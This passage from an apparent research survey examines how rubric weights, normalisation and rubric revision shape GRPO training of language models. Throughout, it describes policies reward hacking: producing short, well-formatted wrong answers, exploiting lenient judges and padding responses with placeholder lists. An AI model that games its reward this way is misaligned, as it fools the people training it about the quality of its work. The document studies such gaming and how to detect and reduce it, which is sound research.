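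Improving a criterion can also backfire if the developer then relies on it too much. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) models markets that use scores people can game. Where scores set prices or wages, making a score somewhat harder to game can increase gaming, because the market's reliance on the score grows faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink. This happens when gaming accounts for most of the variation in the score, and it never happens where scores only determine rank. GRPO falls between these cases because it compares responses with one another but also uses the size of the differences. A developer who partly repairs a badly judged criterion should therefore be cautious about raising its weight.

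### Stated and effective weights under GRPO

Even a well-chosen weight may not have the intended influence, because GRPO uses only differences in reward within a group of responses. A criterion therefore matters to the extent that its scores vary within the group. For a criterion marked as met or not met, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that meet it.

A rubric might have two equally weighted criteria, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. If 1 in 8 responses is correct and 4 in 8 have the right format, the variance is 0.109 for correctness and 0.25 for format. When the two verdicts are uncorrelated, format accounts for 70% of the variance in the reward, even though the weights are equal. Each criterion's share changes as the policy improves.

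| Correct responses | Responses in the right format | Share of spread from correctness | Share of spread from format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0% |

These figures are averages over many groups, because verdicts within a single small group are usually somewhat correlated. In them, format has the most influence early in training, when the policy is still learning the format and rarely solves the problem. Correctness gains influence later, but by then the policy may have settled on short, neatly formatted guesses.

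In longer rubrics, many criteria don't distinguish between the responses in a group. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that, across several models and datasets, between 52% and 80% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. In a weighted sum, changing the weights of those criteria would change every reward in the group equally, so it wouldn't affect which responses training favours.

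Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights, which Li and colleagues give as the reason small weights failed in their experiments. If no response is correct and half are short, short answers get an advantage of +1 and long ones get −1, whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5.

The weights work as intended on problems the policy sometimes solves, but they have no effect on problems it always fails. Suppose one of eight responses is correct but long, four are short and wrong, and three are long and wrong. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the correct response has an advantage of +2.61, and the short wrong ones each have −0.22.

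Leaving out the division restores the difference between the weights. In the group with no correct answers, the advantages become ±0.05 or ±0.25. But Liu and colleagues found that this could stop a model from learning one of its objectives. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for using the required format. With standard GRPO, 76% of its outputs on a test had the right format. Without the division, none did in any of five runs, although average accuracy was nearly the same. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward was probably too small to have much effect.

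### Normalising each reward separately

Another remedy is to standardise each reward before adding them. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) do this by subtracting each reward's group mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one has the same correlation with the final advantage, whatever its original scale.

The effect is clear in a group of eight responses where one is correct but badly formatted, four are correctly formatted but wrong, and three fail both criteria.

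| Response | Number | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| Incorrect, right format | 4 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Incorrect, wrong format | 3 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

Under GRPO, the correct answer gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct answer a larger advantage because correctness is rarer than correct formatting in this group.

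Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score for Japanese by using simpler words and eventually by not writing in Japanese. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model.

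| Model and target language | GRPO | GRPO without the division | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

This is better evidence than most studies of weighting provide because it comes from a held-out judge, but it doesn't fully explain the improvement. Training Qwen with MO-GRPO on Japanese left its accuracy score at 0.67 and raised its readability score only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the judge must have preferred its translations for qualities that neither reward captured well.

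GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, normalises rewards in the same way but adds two steps. It multiplies each normalised reward by its stated weight, then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts. This restores the weights in the group with no correct answers. Before the rescaling, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.1, and a weight of 0.5 gives ±0.5. The rescaling doesn't erase the difference, because it divides the advantages for all prompts by the same number.

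In the tool-calling test, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 81% with GDPO and 76% with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, normalisation alone didn't prevent a loss of accuracy.

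| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward gated on correctness | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward gated on correctness | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Lowering the weight of the ungated length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. With the gate in place, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of long answers, as a developer would expect. This suggests choosing the gate before adjusting the weights.

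Liu and colleagues also added a third reward in programming, for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors on the Codecontests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed, the main goal, hardly changed. On the Taco benchmark, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but at the expense of the share of tests passed, which fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

Normalisation has two weaknesses that matter for rubrics. It magnifies rare verdicts, including wrong ones. If the judge credits only one response in eight with meeting a criterion, that response gets +2.65 for it. Normalisation also doesn't correct for duplicate criteria. If two of a rubric's three criteria always receive the same verdict and the third is independent, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.89 for each duplicate and 0.45 for the independent criterion.

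### Weights that follow the lagging reward

A developer can adjust the weights during training according to how each reward is progressing, rather than keeping them fixed. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). AMRP calculates three numbers for each reward. The first is larger when the reward's average is below the average of all the rewards, the second when the reward varies a lot relative to its own average, and the third when the reward has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies the three numbers and rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

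Suppose three pass-or-fail objectives have steady average scores of 0.2 for correctness, 0.95 for format and 0.95 for length. With the method's default settings, correctness gets a weight of about 2.8, and format and length get about 0.11 each. As the correctness average rises towards the other two, the weights move back towards equality.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. When the three rewards had fixed, equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. The scores below, out of 100, are averages over three sets of test problems. PPO is an older algorithm that compares a response's reward with a second network's prediction instead of with other responses.

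| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal fixed weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| PPO, equal fixed weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| PPO with AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

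AMRP was the only approach that improved accuracy over the untrained model, and it did so with all three algorithms. But replacing GRPO while keeping equal weights recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it by 15 points with GDPO and almost 17 with PPO. The loss therefore came from combining equal weights with GRPO, and weights that work with one algorithm may fail with another.

AMRP improved accuracy, but with GRPO its format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, so some responses reached the length limit before finishing. If a developer valued the three qualities equally, fixed weights would be better, since they averaged 75.4 compared with 66.8 for AMRP. AMRP looks better because accuracy matters more than the equal weights implied. Developers can express such a preference by giving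 AMRP a lasting bias towards one reward, but doubling the weight on accuracy gave an accuracy of 60.2, almost the same as without the bias.

AMRP also helped in answering questions with citations. Llama-3.1-8B's average correctness was 65.7 with AMRP and 37.4 with fixed weights, and its citations improved too. The average gain was less than one point in open-ended conversation, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together and adjusting the weights has little to correct.

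The method assumes that a lagging reward deserves more attention. But a criterion may also lag because it is impossible to meet, the judge marks it badly or it measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues' reward for negative answers would lag on most mathematics problems, so AMRP would probably raise its weight, though nobody has tested this. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, do more to address this when training image generators. They use a separate model to spot early signs of gaming, then remove the weak reward that caused it and return to an earlier version of the generator.

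### Weights from the theory of tests

Yazdani and colleagues treat a rubric as an exam. In item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams, each question has a difficulty and a discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises with the candidate's ability. The researchers train a small network to predict both numbers from each criterion's wording, and update it with the judge's verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the level of quality that best explains a response's whole pattern of passes and failures.

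To distinguish best between responses of nearly equal quality, each criterion's weight should be proportional to how fast the chance of passing it rises with quality, divided by the variance of its verdict. This is Banker and Datar's rule of sensitivity divided by variance, with quality in place of effort. The rule is no longer needed to limit an agent's risk, but it is still useful for estimating quality from noisy verdicts. Because the chance of passing changes with quality, no fixed set of weights is best for every response unless all the criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination.

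The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics. On average, the new reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points more than GRPO with the rubrics' own weights. Gains were larger on hard medical and scientific criteria, at 2.8 to 5.6 points. With two other models, the average was about the same as GRPO's. All three models gave shorter responses than with GRPO on all four datasets, which is encouraging because rubric training can make answers much longer.

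The method can also save money, because it estimates which criteria would be most informative about the current responses, and the judge can check only those. When the judge checked half the criteria, chosen this way, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO's with the full rubric.

None of this is direct evidence of less gaming. GPT-5.5 judged the responses in both training and evaluation, so its mistakes could have inflated the policy's scores. Each version was also trained only once. More fundamentally, the method measures how much a verdict reveals about quality, not how much the criterion matters. If nearly every response includes a safety warning, checking for it may reveal little about which response is better, but leaving it out could still be dangerous.

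The method also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as a single underlying quality rises, which doesn't fit a rubric that asks for both completeness and concision well. It further assumes that, once quality is known, the verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria. The rest was mostly among criteria with similar wording, so near-duplicates can still count more than once.

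### Constraints instead of weights

An earlier paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023), proposed replacing some of the weights with targets. Training continues until each reward reaches its target, the level beyond which further gains tend to make responses worse. Each reward has a multiplier that acts as its weight, rising while the reward is below its target and falling if the reward exceeds it. To find the target, the developer trains a model on the reward without constraints and records the reward level at which a held-out evaluation stops improving.

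Later work has used the idea more narrowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested it as a baseline, using one learned reward model instead of the original study's several rule-based rewards. With a single reward, the test could show when to stop increasing that reward, but not how to balance several. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises one main objective and sets a minimum level for each of the others.

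A minimum level is useful when a developer knows what standard is acceptable but not how to weigh it against other goals. But these constraints normally apply to the policy's average, so a policy that gives urgent advice in 95% of emergencies could meet a 95% minimum and still fail the other patients. A gate applies to every response. Finding a separate target for each reward is practical only for a small, fixed set of rewards, not for rubrics whose criteria change with every prompt.

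### The order of decisions

The evidence supports first deciding which criteria the policy must never trade away, and then setting the weights. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the weight on length became a reliable control only after they made the length reward depend on correctness. Such a gate should cover only a few criteria, which the judge can check reliably and the policy already meets fairly often.

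The next step is to correct for duplicates, because under additive scoring two criteria that reward the same thing double its weight. Neither separate normalisation nor item response theory fully corrects this. A developer can look for pairs with similar wording whose verdicts nearly always agree across many responses, then merge them or split one weight between them. Agreement alone doesn't prove duplication, since a good answer may meet two quite different criteria. Correcting for duplicates isn't enough by itself either, as the failed reweighting in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed.

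The developer can then weight the remaining criteria by how much each one matters, giving less weight to those that some responses meet by fooling the judge. Normalising each criterion first brings its influence closer to what the developer intended, provided that rare passes are usually genuine. Without normalisation, the developer has to allow for differences in variance. In the example where 1 of 8 responses is correct and 4 pass on format, correctness needs about 1.5 times the weight of format to have equal influence, and about 3 times the weight to account for 80% of the variance.

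Before a long training run, the developer can check the effective weights by sampling groups of responses from the policy and calculating their advantages. The correlation between a criterion's verdicts and the advantages is a simple measure of its influence. In the same example, it is 0.55 for correctness and 0.83 for format. A criterion may have a high correlation only because it tends to agree with others, so the developer should also recalculate the advantages without it. If they hardly change, the criterion has little influence of its own. Suspected duplicates should be left out together, because leaving out only one keeps the other in place. These checks use only the judge's existing verdicts, so the developer can repeat them throughout training as the pass rates change.

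## Whether measures should be fixed, varied or dropped

Criteria and weights that work at the start of training may stop working later. As the policy improves, every response may get the same mark on a criterion that once separated good responses from bad ones. Organisations have the same trouble with measures of staff performance, and often replace the measure when this happens.

### How measures wear out

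Marshall Meyer, who studied the bonus plans at GFS, had earlier examined this problem with Vipin Gupta in *The Performance Paradox* (1994). A measure helps an employer compare people only while their results differ, and Meyer and Gupta argue that the differences tend to shrink as the measure is used. People may improve until almost everyone does well, or they may learn to raise the number without doing better work. The organisation may also promote those who score well and lose the rest. Once the scores bunch together, the organisation turns to a new measure that still shows differences. Meyer and Gupta see this turnover as one reason organisations have so many measures that are only weakly correlated.

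Criteria similarly lose most of their influence under GRPO once nearly every response meets them. A developer can't tell from the pass rate whether the policy has learned the skill or learned to fool the judge, and needs a held-out judge to find out.

The US government revised its measures repeatedly under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, which funded local agencies to train disadvantaged jobseekers. Agencies earned extra money if enough of their trainees found work. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied how the agencies responded. At first, the main measure was whether trainees had a job on the day they formally left the programme, which agencies had some freedom to choose. An agency could release trainees as soon as they found work and keep unemployed ones enrolled in the hope that they would find some. The government limited how long agencies could wait, and later measured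 employment about three months after trainees left. It also dropped a measure of cost, which had encouraged cheap, short courses.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke found that the manipulation of leaving dates made the training less effective. Their later paper, *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), compares how closely a measure follows the true goal before and after an organisation starts to reward it. A weaker relationship afterwards is a sign of gaming, and they found such signs in the job-training data. Developers can run the same test on a criterion by comparing scores on it with a held-out judge's ratings, both before and during training. Close agreement before training isn't enough, because training has not yet rewarded the policy for exploiting the criterion.

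### What happens when the reward stops

Removing a measure that people have mastered is safe only if they keep doing the work it measured. In 2014, the British payment scheme for general practitioners stopped paying for many of its indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin et al., 2018) followed 12 indicators that lost payments and six that kept them, at 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients.

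Recorded performance fell on all 12 unpaid indicators within a year, while the six paid ones barely changed. The largest drop was 62.3 percentage points, in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Doctors must enter this advice by hand, so many may have kept giving it but stopped recording it. But thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid also fell, by 12.1 points. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so this drop probably reflects a real change in care.

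Under GRPO, removing a criterion that every response meets has no immediate effect. But if a later version of the policy starts to fail the criterion in some responses, the reward will no longer correct the failure. Whether the policy keeps the behaviour then depends on whether that behaviour competes with something that still earns points.

Organisations also drop measures for reasons unrelated to how well the measures work. In January 2025, the US government ordered its agencies to act against corporate diversity programmes that it considered illegal, and several large companies removed diversity goals from executive bonuses. Disney, for example, replaced a bonus factor for diversity and inclusion with one for talent strategy.

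Some of these measures may also have been weak. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett studied bonus targets for environmental, social and governance goals at large US companies. Only about 2% of the companies that reported their results had missed all of these targets, whereas about a fifth had missed all their financial targets. A target that almost everyone meets is a candidate for replacement on Meyer and Gupta's account. But the timing of the 2025 removals points to legal and political pressure, so the removals are poor evidence that the measures had failed.

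### Keeping people uncertain about the weights

An employer can keep people uncertain about how much each measure will count, instead of replacing a measure after they learn to game it. Ederer, Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) analyse this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In their model, a principal wants an agent to balance two tasks, but only the agent knows which one is easier.

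Suppose an employee has ten hours, and each hour yields 1.1 points on the easier task or 1 point on the harder one. If the employer pays half a unit per point on either task, the employee earns 5.5 units by spending all ten hours on the easier task and 5.25 by splitting them evenly. The employee therefore neglects the harder task.

Now suppose the employer tosses a coin after the work is done to choose one task, and pays one unit per point on that task alone. Ten hours on the easier task earn either 11 or nothing, while an even split earns either 5.5 or 5. The averages are the same as before, but an employee who dislikes risk will prefer the split. If the value of money to the employee is its square root, spending all ten hours on the easier task is worth 1.66 on average and the split is worth 2.29.

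The drawback of uncertainty is that it exposes the employee to more risk for the same total effort. Ederer and colleagues find that it is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done together, the employee only slightly prefers one task, the employee is clearly averse to risk, and the measures contain little noise or their errors are correlated.

This mechanism doesn't carry over to a policy, which is risk-neutral. A policy trained on average reward would choose the easier task in both cases, because 5.5 is more than 5.25. If scoring a random selection of criteria reduces gaming in models, it has to work in some other way.

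### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a method that removes a new random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The method then computes the weighted share of the remaining criteria that were met. The training judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

All responses to a prompt have to be scored on the same selection of measures. In the fever example, answer A would get full marks if the selection contained only the urgent warning and the question about age, while answer B would get full marks if it contained only fluids and taking a temperature. If each answer had its own selection, GRPO would reward whichever answer happened to be scored on measures it did well on.

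The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics averaging about 30 criteria and scientific rubrics averaging about 27. GPT-4o-mini graded responses during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on prompts and criteria not used in training, with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and the scientific test was ResearchQA.

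Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy showed clear gaming. Its held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score the training judge gave it on the same test rose to 72%. The table gives the average held-out scores between steps 400 and 600, after gaming had set in.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
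| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was in science with the 8-billion-parameter model, from 50.4 to 57.4. The share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the held-out judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The training reward on the full rubric was about the same in both runs, at 94.8% without dropout and 95.7% with half the criteria dropped, so slower learning doesn't explain the improvement.

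Dropout helped most on criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the held-out judge passed 41.9% of the criteria requiring comparisons without dropout and 55.9% with half dropped. For criteria requiring examples, the figures were 59.5% and 63.4%. Late in training, the responses without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of those in science reached the length limit.

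Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the larger model's held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, since the best score was 67.5 without dropout and only slightly higher, 69.8, with it. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't run a held-out judge often enough to find the peak. In runs extended to two full passes through the data, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead.

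### How strong the evidence is

The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly every setting had a single training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gap between these two runs is larger than any medical gain in the table. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are about twice that size. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result, because at least one dropout rate helped in every combination of model and subject.

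The explanation for the benefit is also uncertain, and the researchers offer it only as intuition. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping half the criteria only halves each response's lead over its group, on average. It also adds noise, and the amount depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose one response leads by 6 points because it meets a single criterion of weight 6, and another leads by 6 points because it meets six criteria of weight 1. If an independent coin toss decides whether each criterion is kept, both leads average 3, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first response and 1.2 for the second. A shortcut aimed at one criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than a broad improvement does.

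Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping, because a shortcut can still earn points through a copy of the dropped criterion. One medical rubric requires the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria cover nearly the same point about the upper age limit, and one of the three requires a separate section on it. Dropping each criterion independently with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping the three as a block with the same probability removes them half the time.

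*Rubric Dropout* builds such blocks by grouping criteria with similar wording. Dropping blocks raised the late held-out score by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 in medicine, compared with dropping criteria independently. The 2.8 again comes from the medical setting with repeated runs, and compares each method's later run. In the earlier runs, dropping blocks scored 25.1, lower than the 26.2 from dropping criteria independently.

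The researchers also varied the share of criteria dropped in medicine. Removing 20% to 50% gave scores between 28.5 and 30.1 late in training, but removing 60% gave 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 without dropout. They suggest that the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good. That is plausible, but a half-point difference in one run is weak evidence of a threshold. It is safer to conclude that the gain disappeared somewhere above 50%.

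### Favouring criteria that separate responses

POW3R, a method by Tyagi and colleagues (2026), does nearly the opposite. It keeps every criterion but gives more weight to those whose verdicts vary most within a group, because these carry the most information about which responses to prefer. This is similar to an employer following Meyer and Gupta's account by moving to measures that still show differences.

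In *Rubric Dropout*, POW3R did worse than leaving the weights unchanged. Late in training, its held-out score in medicine was 27.0, compared with 28.2, and the training judge wrongly credited 42.2% of criteria, compared with 40.4%. The researchers suggest that scores on a criterion may vary because some responses have begun to exploit it, in which case giving it more weight would speed up the gaming.

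The comparison isn't a full test of POW3R. The rubrics had no category labels, so the researchers couldn't balance weights within categories as the original method does. They also left out its smoothing of the weights over time. The 1.2-point difference is between single runs, so it could be chance. Yazdani and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with POW3R about 0.9 points above plain GRPO on average. But they used the same judge in training and evaluation, so the gain might not appear with a stronger judge.

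### Where dropout fails

Li and colleagues tried random dropping on their small sets of mathematics rewards. They always kept the reward for correctness and dropped the competing reward for half the groups. The table shows single-attempt accuracy at the end of training.

| Rewards | Model | Correctness alone | Plain average or sum | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.7B | 0.310 | 0.119 | 0.166 |
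| Correct and short | 4B | 0.503 | 0.207 | 0.203 |
| Correct and negative | 1.7B | 0.310 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| Correct and negative | 4B | 0.503 | 0.034 | 0.488 |
| All three | 1.7B | 0.310 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| All three | 4B | 0.503 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Dropout prevented the collapse in one of six cases. With all three rewards, it made no difference, and both models gave short, negative and almost always wrong answers. Gating on correctness prevented the collapse in all six cases.

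The one success was also the only case in which a weight of 0.1 on the competing reward had prevented collapse. This suggests that dropping a reward half the time acts much like reducing its weight. An example with a group of eight answers supports this. Suppose one answer is correct but long, four are short and wrong, and three are long and wrong. A short wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 when both rewards count and −0.38 when only correctness counts. The average is +0.20, so training still reinforces it, though much less than the correct answer, which averages +1.71. If no answer in the group is correct, scoring on correctness alone gives no signal, so training reinforces the short answers in the half of the steps that use both rewards and does not penalize them in the rest.

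These results are compatible with the gains on long rubrics. A rubric with 30 criteria has many partly independent requirements, so a shortcut that satisfies a few generic ones loses some of its reward whenever those are dropped. With only two or three rewards, a shortcut earns a large share of the total whenever its reward is present. Random dropping can reduce a policy's reliance on any one of many criteria, but it doesn't prioritize the most important one.

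### Revising a rubric before training

Dropout changes which criteria count but not what they require. Shan and Shao describe reward gaming as overfitting to one brittle version of a rubric when many others would have been reasonable. That view also supports revising what the criteria require.

Most of the revision can happen before training. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a language model draft five rubrics for a prompt and keep the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. They then add criteria in four steps and remove any criterion from the result if the weak model passes it clearly more often than the strong one, or if a reviewing model finds that an evasive or poor answer could satisfy it. They evaluate each version by using it to rank responses from eight other models, some of them newer, and calculating the correlation with the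 ranking from expert-written rubrics.

| Stage | Average number of criteria | Correlation with experts' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Add criteria from the other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Add requirements missed in the prompt | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Add criteria against flaws in deliberately bad answers | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Add what is missing from answers that meet every criterion | 31.0 | 0.395 |
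| Prune | 26.7 | 0.408 |

The first criteria added, four on average, brought no improvement. Most of the improvement came from adding another 3.7 criteria based on flawed answers, and removing 4.3 criteria then helped further. *Rubric Armor* had similarly found that flawed answers were the best source of repairs. A second round of adding and removing criteria raised the correlation to 0.428.

The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the finished rubrics. It scored 4.5% higher, in relative terms, on held-out HealthBench prompts than the same model trained on a competing method's rubrics, and the advantage held with two other judges. They didn't train a policy on the unpruned rubrics, so the experiment can't show how much pruning contributed to that result.

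### Adding criteria as the policy changes

People revising a rubric before training can't anticipate every trick the policy will discover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for adding criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares a response from the current policy with one from an earlier version and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose a chemistry rubric only requires an answer to say that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers may both say so, while one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. The language model can then write a criterion based on that difference.

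Eight such comparisons yield about eight new criteria per prompt after duplicates are removed. The method adds these to the original human-written criteria, which average 10 to 18 per prompt and always stay. It starts again with an empty list of new criteria at each step, so they are replaced rather than accumulated.

Rezaei and colleagues give a formal reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and others that it lacks. The error in the training update then satisfies

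error ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G reflects how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion at its true weight lowers this limit. But the result assumes a perfect judge and correct weights for everything already in the rubric, and it only limits the error, so the actual error need not fall with each addition.

The experiments compared several ways of adding criteria while training Qwen2.5-7B on everyday prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't used in training, assigned the rubric scores on held-out prompts.

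| Criteria used in training | Held-out rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus the same fixed list for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from comparison with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Plus criteria from comparison with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

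All four additions lengthened the rubric, but the fixed list lowered the held-out rubric score. Criteria from comparisons did best overall. Their gain on AlpacaEval shrank from about eight points to between two and four after correction for length, so much of it came from longer answers. Some of the new criteria directly discouraged gaming, for example by requiring an answer to avoid excessive lists. But the researchers report scores at the end of training and don't measure how far the training reward diverged from the held-out judge, so the evidence for better answers is stronger than the evidence for less gaming.

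### Adding and removing at the same time

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) both add and remove criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. Each prompt starts with criteria based on an initial web search, and these stay throughout training. At every step, a language model reads all the current responses and writes positive criteria, which reward useful knowledge that appears in some responses, and negative criteria, which penalise bad habits such as copying source text word for word to make citations look precise.

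To limit the rubric's size, the method deletes any added criterion on which all responses score the same. It ranks the others by how much their scores vary and keeps only a fixed number from the top. Training on the initial criteria alone, without revision, lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points. The gap widened as training went on, as one would expect if the new criteria capture things that appear only later.

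The deletion rule doesn't distinguish between three reasons a criterion may stop varying: every response meets it, none does, or the judge wrongly credits them all. Only the first is a good reason to retire it. A criterion that no response meets may describe the next skill the policy needs to learn, and one that the judge always wrongly credits needs rewording. Keeping the criteria that vary most also resembles POW3R, so it could favour those that the policy has begun to exploit. The new negative criteria may offset this, but Shao and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately in this comparison.

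### Changing the wording and the weights

The number of criteria can also stay the same while their content changes. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) start from a judging error that a longer rubric wouldn't fix. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

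Their method pauses training at intervals to clarify criteria that the policy's responses have shown to be ambiguous. For example, instead of requiring an answer to consider the patient's location, a clarified criterion requires it to ask for the location. A change takes effect only if it preserves the original requirement and makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses. The method also gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails, but limits the weights so that an optional criterion can't outrank an essential one. The judge must also check separately whether a response contains the required content and whether it supports that content.

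Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard with the full method and 10.6 with GRPO on a fixed rubric. When the researchers trained a new policy on the final rubric without further changes, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, because criteria added late address errors that an untrained policy doesn't yet make.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The final rubric did worse than the original fixed rubric did with GRPO, so the runs may have differed in some other way, or chance may have played a part, since each result comes from one run. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored 13.3 with a fixed rubric, so changing the algorithm helped as much here as all the revisions did. But the full method did better than this variant on most of the other comparisons.

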